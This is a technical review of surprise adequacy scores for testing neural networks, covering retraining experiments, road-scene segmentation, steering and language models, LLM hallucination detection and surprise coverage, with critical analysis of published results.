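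The first half is much weaker. An input that is absent from the training data can still produce a familiar trace. In the earlier one-neuron example, where two classes have mean activations of −2 and 2, an input from the first class might produce an activation of exactly 2. Its MDSA for the predicted class is then 0, and the network predicts the wrong class with almost complete confidence. A label for that input would be valuable because the network's behaviour shows no sign of the mistake.

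Carlini–Wagner digits come close to this in practice. In the last hidden layer of the 2018 digit network, they were generally less surprising than ordinary digits by LSA, yet the network misclassified about 91% of them. The BIM-B results also count against the necessity claim, because images from the least surprising quarter of the range made the better training set. This evidence is limited because those images were unsurprising only compared with other attacked images.

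Kim and colleagues also raise the possibility that the result depends on how well trained the network already is. Almost any extra data may help an undertrained network, while almost none may help a well-trained one. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that surprise suits networks that are not yet well trained and uncertainty suits those that are. Their experiments used only networks with over 90% accuracy, so they did not test the claim about less well-trained networks.

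### Against random choice and uncertainty

Neither version of the experiment included plain random selection or selection by the network's own uncertainty. The results therefore can't show whether surprise helps at all, or whether it improves on uncertainty enough to be worth the extra computation. The 2023 article leaves the use of surprise in active learning to future research.

Ma and colleagues had already run both comparisons. Their best uncertainty scores, which combined the class probabilities with the variation under dropout, led to accuracy gains up to 80% larger than those from random choice and surprise on one image dataset, and up to 29% larger on the other. Like the 77.5%, these are best-case relative figures, so if random choice added one percentage point, an 80% larger gain would be 1.8 points.

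Surprise did better in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* by Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022), which used networks that classified German traffic signs and natural scenes. The study ordered the retraining images by LSA, DSA or neuron coverage, or at random, but did not test uncertainty. It added the images gradually and recorded the best accuracy on a test set of original and FGSM-attacked images.

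| Retraining method and dataset | LSA | DSA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, all images: signs | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| From scratch, all images: scenes | 0.715 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| From existing weights, all images: signs | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.936 |
| From existing weights, all images: scenes | 0.669 | 0.695 | 0.686 |
| From existing weights, attacked images only: signs | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
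| From existing weights, attacked images only: scenes | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.630 |

The two surprise scores, LSA and DSA, each beat random choice in three of the six rows. Durán and colleagues conclude that selecting by surprise works best because one of the two scores leads in five rows, but this compares the better of two surprise results with a single random one.

The clearest advantage of choosing inputs by surprise is that retraining needs fewer of them. When the traffic-sign network was retrained from its existing weights, DSA reached its best accuracy of 0.953 with 14,400 of the 36,366 candidate images, while random choice needed all of them to reach 0.936. Only 5,000 of the 36,366 candidates were attacked images. A score that detects attacks well will select these early, and half of the test set was also attacked images. When all the candidates were attacked images, random choice did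 better on traffic signs. Surprise may therefore have helped mainly by separating attacked images from ordinary ones, which is easier than picking the most instructive attacked images.

Both this study and the one by Ma and colleagues print the formula for LSA without its negative logarithm. Ranking inputs by the printed formula would put the most familiar ones first. Durán and colleagues used code published by the inventors of the scores, so the error is probably only in the text of their paper.

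In their 2022 replication, Weiss and Tonella report that DeepGini outperforms various surprise and neuron coverage measures for active learning, and that simpler uncertainty scores do equally well.

The broadest comparison is the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which measured accuracy only on inputs left out of retraining. Retraining on 50 to 200 inputs selected by LSA raised accuracy by an average of 4.46 points over 30 settings, compared with 4.04 points for random selection. LSA's average was the highest of the 15 methods, but more than half of its total gain came from two settings with adversarial images, one for digits and one for steering. When the test data resembled the training data, no method raised accuracy much, and some lowered it.

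DSA found the most mistakes of any method, 105 among an average of 125 selected inputs, but was the worst for retraining, with an average loss of 0.28 points over the 22 classification settings. DeepGini found 59 mistakes and gained 3.59 points.

Most of DSA's loss comes from the Android malware detectors. On apps from 2018 and 2019, retraining on DSA's selection cut accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Zhang and colleagues retrained these networks on the selected apps alone, and the networks had misclassified nearly all the apps that DSA selected. If most of those were missed malware, for example, the network could learn to call almost everything malware. Mixing in ordinary training data might prevent this. Without the seven Android settings, DSA gains 3.6 points on average, still less than DeepGini's 4.4 and LSA's 4.9. The suspicion that the code compares inputs by their true labels applies here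 too, so these figures are weak evidence about DSA itself.

The ranking of methods for retraining also changes with the labelling budget, far more than the ranking for finding mistakes does. One method uses the standard deviation of features from a separate, pretrained network to select a varied set of inputs. Its average gain rose from 0.89 points with 50 inputs to 4.76 with 200, moving it from last place to first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger sets covering more of the feature space, and recommend varied inputs when the budget is large.

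They also retrained one network that classifies film reviews, using budgets of 500 to 1,000 inputs. Choosing the inputs at random raised its accuracy by 4.5 points and choosing them with DeepGini raised it by 3.4, while choosing them with LSA lowered it by 1.0 and with DSA by 3.4.

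## Surprise in segmentation, driving and language tasks

Most of the networks discussed so far produce one activation trace and one predicted class for each input. A network that segments a street scene labels every pixel, a steering network outputs an angle, and a language model generates text of varying length. To compute a surprise score for these networks, a tester has to decide what the trace is, which training traces to compare it with, and what counts as a mistake.

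### Segmenting road scenes at Hyundai

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, lane marking or vehicle. Labelling images for this task is expensive because a person has to colour in each region by hand. Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google Cloud's public prices in their November 2020 study with the company. Google charged $0.87 per segment per worker. With five to ten segments per frame, three workers per frame and 24 frames per second, labelling one second of video costs roughly $300 to $600.

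Hyundai's network takes images of 512 by 336 pixels but classifies them on a coarser grid of 64 by 42 points. It computes class probabilities from a feature vector at each grid point, then upsamples the probabilities to the full image size, so most pixels have no feature vector of their own. Kim and colleagues added a layer that upsamples the features instead, which gives every pixel a trace. Each grid point covers 8 by 8 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar traces.

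The class of the pixel takes the place of the class of the image. The procedure has four steps:

1. From each of 10,000 training images, sample 100 pixels of every class present, going by the human labels. Then keep 10,000 traces per class.
2. Fit LSA's density, or MDSA's mean and covariance matrix, to the traces of each class.
3. In a new image, sample 1,000 pixels of each class that the network predicts, and score them against that class.
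4. Average the scores, so that the image has one surprise value per class.

Averaging can hide small objects. Suppose the network labels a motorcycle as road, and the motorcycle takes up 1% of the area labeled road. About 10 of the 1,000 sampled pixels then fall on it. If those pixels score 20 and the rest score 8, the image's average for road rises only from 8 to 8.12. If the network labels nothing in the image as a vehicle, there is no vehicle score either. A map of per-pixel scores, which Kim and colleagues also produced, would show the motorcycle much more clearly than the ranking of images does.

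### Surprise and segmentation quality

The first test used 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images, all video frames from fisheye cameras on a data-collection car. Kim and colleagues measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions divided by the total area they cover together. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

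The table gives the rank correlation between an image's surprise for a class and its IoU for that class. A negative value means that more surprising images have worse segmentations.

| Class | Test images | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

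"Void" means everything outside the road, and Kim and colleagues expected a weak correlation for it because those areas have no features in common. The other correlations are good, considering that the scores need no labels for the new images. MDSA does about as well as LSA and is much faster, processing 54,980 pixels per second compared with 249 for LSA.

Part of the correlation may come from the size of the regions. An error of a few pixels along the edge lowers the IoU far more for a small, distant car than for a large one. Upsampling also blends the features on either side of an edge, so a small region has a larger share of mixed and possibly surprising traces. If this effect is strong, ranking images by the size of the predicted region might work nearly as well as ranking them by surprise. The published p-values, some below $10^{-100}$, do not rule this out. They also treat the images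 as independent, although frames from the same video can be almost identical.

The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles at once, or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising ones showed mostly empty road. This may be the study's most practical result, because an engineer can use such a list to decide to collect more footage at night, without anyone labelling a frame.

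### Leaving images unlabelled

Kim and colleagues then simulated a company that saves money by labelling only part of its test set. They ranked the test images by MDSA and accepted the network's own segmentation of the least surprising ones as correct. Since they had labels for all the images, they could check how much error this introduced.

When they skipped 40% of the images, vehicles in the skipped images had an average IoU of about 0.9. The procedure assumes 1.0, so it would overestimate the average over the whole test set by about 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. When they skipped half of the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. They conclude that a company can save 30 to 50% of the labelling cost with negligible effect on the evaluation.

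Whether 0.04 is negligible depends on what the evaluation is for. It hardly matters for a rough check of progress, but retraining the network on thousands of extra images in the same study improved the IoU for vehicles by only 0.04 to 0.06. The limit of 0.5 is lenient, and the share of bad segmentations among the skipped images rises as the limit increases to 0.9.

The experiment has no control in which the company skips images at random. If 6% of all images had an IoU below 0.5, about 6% of randomly skipped images would too, and MDSA's 5% would be hardly better. The correlations suggest a larger advantage, but its size is unknown. Comparing MDSA with the class probabilities, which the network already computes for every pixel, would have been just as useful.

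Errors on familiar scenes are a more serious danger. If the people who labelled the training data regularly marked tram tracks as lane markings, the network would learn to do the same. Tram tracks would then produce familiar activation traces, so new images of them would be left unlabelled and the network's errors on them would count as correct answers. Skipping the labelling of low-surprise images concentrates such errors in the unlabelled part of the test set, where adding more images does not reveal them.

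As a safeguard, engineers can label a small random sample of the skipped images. If 5% of the skipped images have bad segmentations, a sample of 100 would contain about five, enough to show the engineers what sort of mistake they are accepting.

### Retraining the segmentation network

A second collection campaign supplied 60,532 training images and 10,000 test images, with separate classes for the bodies and wheels of vehicles. Kim and colleagues trained a base network on 16,750 randomly chosen training images, then trained nine more networks, each with extra images that contained vehicles. The extra images came from the most surprising 30%, the least surprising 30%, or a random sample of all the remaining images with vehicles. The base network had an IoU of 0.3831 for vehicle bodies, and the table gives the results for the other nine.

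| Images added | Most surprising | Least surprising | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.4329 | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | 0.4397 | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | 0.4417 |

Each way of choosing images did best in one row. Kim and colleagues "cautiously suggest" that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few. This rests on a lead of 0.0024 over the least surprising images in the first row. But doubling the number of surprising images lowered the IoU by 0.0076, about three times that lead. More data of the same kind should not lower the IoU, so the drop probably reflects chance in training. Averaged over the three sizes, the least surprising images did best.

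The same three winners appear in the results for wheels, but these results add little because they come from the same ten networks. Kim and colleagues trained only one network for each combination because of limited computing power. The study's conclusion that surprise can "effectively guide" the choice of images for retraining does not follow from these numbers.

The result on segmentation quality is much stronger, though it also comes from one company's network and cameras. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because the published description omits details of the network and the images are Hyundai's own, but they could run the same procedure on public images of street scenes.

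### Steering networks

Dave-2 and Chauffeur predict a steering angle from a car's camera images. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested both models on data from Udacity's self-driving challenge, with 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images. They used the output of one convolutional layer as the trace, an early layer in Dave-2. Because steering angles aren't divided into classes, only LSA and MDSA apply, and both compare each new image with the whole training set.

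MDSA measures distance from a single mean, so using one large comparison group causes the same problem as it did with the two ways of writing a 7. If most of the training images show straight road, an ordinary bend can score as more surprising than an image that resembles neither straight road nor a bend. Grouping the training images by curvature or using the clustered version of MDSA would avoid this.

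Kim and colleagues plotted accuracy against surprise for classifiers, but for the steering networks they looked at altered road scenes with low, medium and high surprise scores and judged whether the higher-scoring ones looked stranger. The alterations for Chauffeur included rotation, shearing, blur and brightness changes, and images with higher scores were harder to recognize. The pattern was similar for Dave-2, which they tested with changed lighting and black rectangles, but some high-scoring images were barely distorted and had only a brownish tinge, which was rare in the training data.

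The visual comparison does not measure steering error, so it cannot show whether images with high surprise are harder to steer on. The brownish images show a straight road, and the network may well steer correctly on them. An early layer probably responds strongly to colour and texture, so a high score there need not mean a difficult steering decision. The natural test would be to correlate surprise with the difference between the predicted angle and the human driver's angle.

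Zhang and colleagues counted steering errors in their 2026 comparison. LSA did better than random selection on three steering networks and worse on the fourth. On this evidence, a high LSA does not reliably predict a steering error.

### Warning of failures on the road

A surprise score could also serve as a supervisor in a moving car. Weiss and Tonella describe a supervisor as a component that monitors the network and starts a safe fallback when the network is likely to be wrong. For example, the car might switch on its warning lights and slowly stop. Weiss and Tonella list surprise scores among the possible supervisors, along with PURE, a framework for networks that predict numbers. PURE's developers designed it for self-driving cars.

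The case for surprise is stronger here than in classification, because a steering network has no class probabilities to use instead. Monte Carlo dropout needs many runs for each image and an ensemble needs several trained networks, while MDSA needs one run and a little arithmetic. For Dave-2, Kim and colleagues report that computing MDSA took 0.08 seconds and computing LSA took 68 seconds. The 0.08 seconds is far too short to include running the training images through the network, but it shows that the score itself takes little time to compute.

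A supervisor must meet a stricter standard than a score used to order tests. At 24 frames per second, a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm about every four seconds if the errors were independent. Averaging the score over a second or two would help, but it would delay warnings.

A single wrong steering angle may do no harm, because the next frame corrects it, but a series of small errors in the same direction can take the car out of its lane. Weiss and Tonella point out that, with few exceptions, researchers evaluate supervisors on the network's errors and not on failures of the whole system. The exceptions they cite use autoencoders, which measure novelty from the camera image rather than from the steering network's activations, so good results for those supervisors do not carry over to LSA or MDSA.

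### Answering questions about a paragraph

Text has no fixed length, so the number of activations differs from one input to the next. Kim and Yoo studied question answering in 2020 with BiDAF, a network that takes a paragraph and a question and selects a phrase from the paragraph as the answer. For each word of the paragraph, one of its layers combines information about the word and the question in a vector of 3,200 values. To get one trace of fixed length per question, Kim and Yoo averaged these vectors over all the words. Answers have no classes, so they compared each trace with those of all the training questions.

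The data came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, with 87,599 questions for training and 10,570 for testing. BiDAF answered only 45% of the test questions exactly right. The average LSA was −158.4 for correct answers and −152.8 for wrong ones. This difference is highly statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of about 24. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference corresponds to an AUC-ROC of about 0.57.

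The scores work better for the most surprising questions. The next table compares the 100 most surprising questions with random sets of 100. Each word's vector has four equal parts, and Kim and Yoo also computed LSA for each part separately.

| Score | Exact answers, most surprising | Exact answers, random |
|---|---|---|
| MDSA, whole trace | 27% | 44.6% |
| LSA, whole trace | 31% | 45.4% |
| LSA, first quarter | 44% | 44.4% |
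| LSA, second quarter | 30% | 46.0% |
| LSA, third quarter | 38% | 42.2% |
| LSA, fourth quarter | 30% | 45.0% |

With MDSA, a tester who labels 100 answers would find 73 mistakes instead of about 55. Kim and Yoo write that every version selects questions with clearly worse answers, but the first quarter does no better than chance. That quarter represents the words of the paragraph before the network has combined them with the question, while the other three quarters all involve the question. An unusual paragraph may therefore matter less than an unusual pairing of paragraph and question, although samples of 100 are too small to settle this.

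The traces for "when", "who" and "how" questions also formed separate clusters, while those for "what" questions spread widely. The question word would be an obvious substitute for the missing class, so that a "when" question is compared only with other "when" questions. Kim and Yoo did not try this, and they did not compare surprise with the network's confidence in its answer.

### Classifying texts and tagging names

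In 2021, Kim and Yoo extended the work to three tasks, using a different trace for each. A text classifier condenses the text into one vector before assigning a label, so the trace and the class are defined as they are for images. In entity tagging, the network marks each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organization, another kind of name, or none of these. Each word has its own trace, and its tag is the class. For question answering, they replaced the average over the paragraph with the traces of the answer's first and last words, joined end to end.

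Kim and Yoo sorted the test inputs by surprise and plotted how accuracy changed, as in the earlier image experiments. On film reviews and news articles, where the classifiers were up to 95% accurate, texts with higher surprise under LSA, DSA and MDSA had more errors. Entropy also did well, but two scores based on running the network 100 times with dropout did poorly. On SST-5, which asks for one of five grades of sentiment, the dropout scores did better than surprise and entropy. That classifier was only 45% accurate, and Kim and Yoo suspect that traces from a badly trained network are a poor basis for comparison.

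Entity tagging was harder for the surprise measures. The three networks tagged more than 97% of words correctly in CoNLL-2003, a set of 22,137 English sentences. For some tags, LSA or MDSA could not separate easy words from difficult ones, and in a few cases the networks made fewer errors on the surprising words. The multimodal versions, which allow several clusters within one tag, often fixed this. Words with the same tag plausibly form several groups, because a name can appear in many kinds of sentence.

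DSA worked reliably on this task without clustering, probably because a nearest neighbour can come from any group. The article describes DSA with both distances measured from the new input, which is the repaired form. If the code matches the description, the good results are some evidence for the repair.

Question answering remained difficult. For DocQA, one of the four networks tested, questions with high LSA could get better answers than those with low LSA. For BiDAF, MDSA made no difference, although it had worked in 2020. Both the trace and the network had changed since then, and the new BiDAF was far more accurate, so either change could be responsible. Clustering reduced these problems but did not remove them.

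### Hidden states of large language models

A large language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer produces a vector of activations called a hidden state, which corresponds to the activation trace. A 200-token answer from a 32-layer model has 6,400 hidden states, so a tester has to choose which tokens to use as well as which layer.

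Early scores averaged the hidden states over the whole answer. Another approach uses only the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. EigenScore, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), takes this hidden state from each of several answers to the same question and measures how widely the states spread. It therefore detects disagreement among the model's answers rather than distance from earlier data.

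Choosing a comparison group is also difficult, because the text used to train a language model is vast and usually secret. Researchers instead use the model's own answers to a much smaller set of questions. *LPDS* (2026) uses a particularly narrow group, the model's correct responses to other versions of the same problem, so responses are grouped by problem template instead of by class. It averages the hidden states of a new response at one chosen layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that group.

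*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to make such distances useful. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets and measured performance by the prediction–rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers rises as the answers with the highest uncertainty scores are discarded. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

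Distances computed from an answer's average hidden state scored near or below 0 in most cases. They were somewhat useful on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but the model's probability for its own answer did better even there. Computing a distance for every token and averaging them worked better on ten of the eleven datasets. The middle layers were usually best for this version.

The amount of data may explain part of the improvement. A hidden state in a model of this size has thousands of values, so estimating the covariance matrix takes many thousands of traces. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each provide 100,000 token vectors, but only 1,000 vectors if each answer is averaged.

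Fitting the mean and covariance only to good-quality answers also helped, raising the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. The score then measures how much an answer differs from the model's correct answers, rather than how unfamiliar it is. This is closer to what the user wants to know, but somebody has to check the reference answers first.

Because the best layer varies, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained a linear regression on the distances from all layers, with or without the answer's probability as an extra input. The table shows the results for Llama with the relative Mahalanobis distance and general text as the background.

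| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances, all layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
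| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last column is some of the best evidence that activations contain information about mistakes that the output probability lacks. On multiple-choice questions, activations and probability together predict mistakes far better than either alone. A regression on the probability alone could not have produced this improvement, because it can only keep or reverse the order in which the probability ranks the answers.

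But the regression learns from labelled answers and can give any layer a negative weight, in which case a larger distance at that layer would count as evidence of a correct answer. The result therefore supports using distances as features for a trained predictor, but it is weaker evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause mistakes.

The predictor also depends on the kinds of questions in its training data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on the other datasets and tested it on the one left out, the combined score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, well below the 0.28 of the probability alone. A hybrid that merges the two scores by a separate rule did better, scoring 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU. These methods add 5 to 8% to the time it takes to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers add 315 to 700%.

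Without such training, the distances do badly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on three small open models, two from the Llama 2 family and one from Mistral. It used four tasks to test whether high scores go with hallucinations, which are statements not supported by the given text or by the knowledge the model is expected to have. Both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance were among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The probability of the whole answer was a strong baseline that takes little computation, but no score was reliable in every setting.

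Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not look unusual inside the model, because the model produces it in the same way as every other answer. Surprise measures have the same weakness in the Hyundai experiment, where a network can be wrong about a scene that appeared many times in its training data. A language model trained on many copies of a false claim will probably repeat it with ordinary hidden states.

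Studies of surprise should copy their control for answer length. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to a given text, the larger Llama model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone gave an AUC-ROC of 0.75 there, higher than any of the uncertainty scores.

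## Surprise coverage as a measure of a whole test suite

LSA, DSA and MDSA rate one input at a time. Surprise coverage turns these ratings into a single percentage for a whole test suite, on the theory that a good suite ranges from very familiar inputs to very strange ones. The tester chooses a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ for the score, divides the range between them into $n$ equal intervals, and counts the intervals that contain at least one input:

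$$\mathrm{SC}(X)=\frac{|\{b_i : \mathrm{SA}(x)\in b_i \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{n}$$

$$b_i=\left(L+\tfrac{(i-1)(U-L)}{n},\ L+\tfrac{i(U-L)}{n}\right]$$

Here $X$ is the suite and SA is any of the three scores. In 2018, Kim and colleagues started the range at 0, which ignores every negative LSA value. They added the lower bound in the 2023 article, where they set the LSA range for the steering network Chauffeur from −70 to 0. The original formula would have ignored that entire range.

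### The same inputs with different bounds

A suite of four inputs has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. With a lower bound of 0 and four intervals, its coverage depends on the upper bound:

| Upper bound | Intervals filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The number of intervals matters just as much. With an upper bound of 1, the same four inputs cover 100% of two intervals, 40% of ten and 0.4% of 1,000.

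Kim and colleagues compare the upper bound on surprise to the limit that testers place on path coverage, which measures how many routes through a program the tests take. A program with a loop can have infinitely many routes, so testers have to limit how many they count. The upper bound on surprise also keeps irrelevant inputs from counting toward coverage, but nobody knows in advance the score above which inputs are irrelevant.

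If the tester uses the highest observed score as the upper bound, adding an input can lower coverage. For example, if a fifth input scores 4 and the tester raises the bound from 1 to 4, coverage falls from 75% to 50%. The bounds therefore have to stay fixed while the suite changes.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues used 1,000 intervals for every network and set the bounds of each range by hand. Their LSA range was −180 to 2,000 for the digit network and 0 to 80 for Dave-2, so one interval is 2.2 wide for the digit network and 0.08 wide for Dave-2. Coverage of 40% on one network and 60% on another therefore does not show which suite is more varied.

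Transforming the score can change coverage even if the inputs stay in the same order. Four inputs with squared Mahalanobis distances of 1, 4, 9 and 16 fill three of four equal intervals between 0 and 16, so coverage is 75%. Taking square roots gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which fill all four equal intervals between 0 and 4, so coverage rises to 100%.

### What a filled interval leaves out

Each input fills at most one interval, so 100 inputs can cover at most 10% of 1,000 intervals. With 1,000 inputs, full coverage would require each input to land in a different interval. If scores were uniformly random across the range, 1,000 inputs would cover about 63% of the intervals on average. Real scores bunch together, and the 10,000 ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 cover only 34% of the LSA intervals.

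Once an interval contains one input, more inputs there don't raise coverage. A tester could keep one image from each of the 343 filled intervals, discard the other 9,657 and report the same coverage. Finding the smallest suite with the same coverage is trivial here, but it is hard in ordinary software because one test can cover many statements. The reduced suite would be strange, though, because a score that thousands of images share would have the same weight as a score that occurred once.

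Coverage also ignores the class of the input. A "1" and a "7" with the same score fill the same interval, so a suite made up entirely of 7s could match the coverage of a balanced one. Counting intervals separately for each class would fix this, but a ten-class network would then need ten times as many intervals. Coverage ignores the kind of input too. A blurred photograph and one taken at night may have equal scores and still test different weaknesses.

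### Adding adversarial images

To see how coverage responds to more varied inputs, Kim and colleagues started with the ordinary test set and added 1,000 adversarial images from each attack in turn. Strong activation coverage counts neurons whose activation exceeds its maximum on the training data. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Images in the suite | LSA coverage | DSA coverage | MDSA coverage | Strong activation coverage | Neuron coverage |
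|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set only | 34.3 | 64.8 | 31.1 | 8.4 | 63.9 |
| + FGSM | 38.8 | 68.0 | 35.2 | 9.9 | 64.1 |
| + BIM-A | 39.8 | 68.8 | 37.0 | 10.2 | 64.1 |
| + BIM-B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 52.6 | 64.1 |
| + JSMA | 79.5 | 79.9 | 72.6 | 53.9 | 64.3 |
| + Carlini–Wagner | 80.0 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 64.7 |

Unusual inputs clearly raise surprise coverage but barely change neuron coverage. However, BIM-B images alone account for 39 of the 46 points that LSA coverage gains. LSA separates these images from ordinary ones almost perfectly on this network, so they fall in intervals that ordinary images had left empty.

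The table does not show that coverage tracks the number of mistakes. Before any retraining, the network misclassified every BIM-A and BIM-B image, yet adding a thousand BIM-A images filled 10 new intervals, while adding a thousand BIM-B images filled 391. The order of the steps cannot explain this difference, because BIM-A came earlier, when more intervals were empty. The Carlini–Wagner images, 98% of which the network misclassified, filled five new intervals.

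As in the *DeepGauge* experiments, the enlarged suites were not compared with suites of the same size containing only ordinary images. Every step added the same number of images, so size cannot explain the jump at BIM-B, but it could explain some of the small rises. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for k-multisection coverage, which counts how many sections of each neuron's training range a suite reaches. On another CIFAR-10 network, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

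Kim and colleagues also conclude that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria, except plain neuron coverage. Their experiment is a weak test of this, because any two criteria that respond to the added images will rise together.

### One test set, many networks

Experiments on whether coverage predicts failure have varied the network, the retraining data, the mixture of inputs and the size of the test suite. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from which of these they chose to vary.

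Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, varied the network and kept the test set fixed for each dataset. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial images, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They then used each dataset's standard test set to measure eight kinds of coverage, including those based on LSA and DSA.

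They measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change in the input can change the output, so lower is better.

Coverage mostly had no significant correlation with either. On CIFAR-10, networks with higher LSA coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores, the opposite of what a tester would hope for. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and CLEVER, also on CIFAR-10. Across these networks, LSA and DSA coverage correlated with plain neuron coverage but not with the boundary criteria. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Kim and colleagues reported. Which criteria correlate with each other seems to depend on whether the networks or the inputs vary.

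This part of the study is weaker evidence against surprise coverage than the study's title suggests. Running a test set does not change a network, so there is little reason to expect a well-covered network to be more robust. Likewise, testing an ordinary program improves it only when someone fixes the faults that the tests reveal. LSA values from different networks are also not comparable, so if Dong and colleagues used the same bounds for every design, the differences in LSA coverage may mostly reflect the size of the activations.

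In a more relevant experiment, they compared the coverage gained by adding adversarial images to the test set with the robustness gained by retraining on such images. The two gains were not correlated for LSA or DSA. The only significant correlation was negative, and it was for a criterion that counts the most active neurons in each layer.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues on a similar question. It uses DeepHunter, a program that alters existing images to find new coverage, and gradually adds the altered images to the training set. None of the measures of network quality rose steadily with coverage. The replication also found that images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than altered images that left it unchanged. This comparison is the right control, but both studies tested neuron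 coverage and related measures, so they are only indirect evidence against surprise coverage.

### One network, different mixtures

Chen and colleagues kept suite size fixed. For each of nine combinations of dataset and network, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, randomly varying the share of adversarial inputs, and calculated the rank correlation between that share and coverage. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results. They set the bounds to the lowest and highest scores among all the test inputs, as the measure's inventors advised.

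The next table gives the range of correlations across the attacks tested. The last column uses only suites of ordinary inputs and gives the correlation between LSA coverage and the share of inputs the network got wrong.

| Data and network | LSA coverage, mixed | DSA coverage, mixed | LSA coverage, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 | −0.02 |
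| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.20 to −0.01 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Steering, Dave-2 | 0.96 to 0.99 | – | 0.07 |
| Steering, Chauffeur | 0.71 to 0.99 | – | 0.01 |
| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

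LSA coverage rises with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine, more than for any of the five neuron-based criteria in the study. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing a network's behaviour with its training data is more promising than counting neurons. On the harder image datasets, though, the link disappears or reverses.

One reason is that on ImageNet with ResNet-50, adversarial and ordinary images get similar scores. The other is that on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, many adversarial images get higher scores, but those scores are so close together that they fill only a few intervals.

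The VGG-16 result exposes a general weakness of coverage, which depends on how widely the scores are spread rather than how high they are. If ordinary inputs were spread evenly over the lower 500 of 1,000 score intervals and adversarial inputs over the upper 500, a suite of 1,000 ordinary inputs would cover about 43% of the intervals. A suite of the same size would cover about 63% if half its inputs were adversarial, and about 43% if all of them were. The correlation between coverage and the adversarial share would be close to zero, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly.

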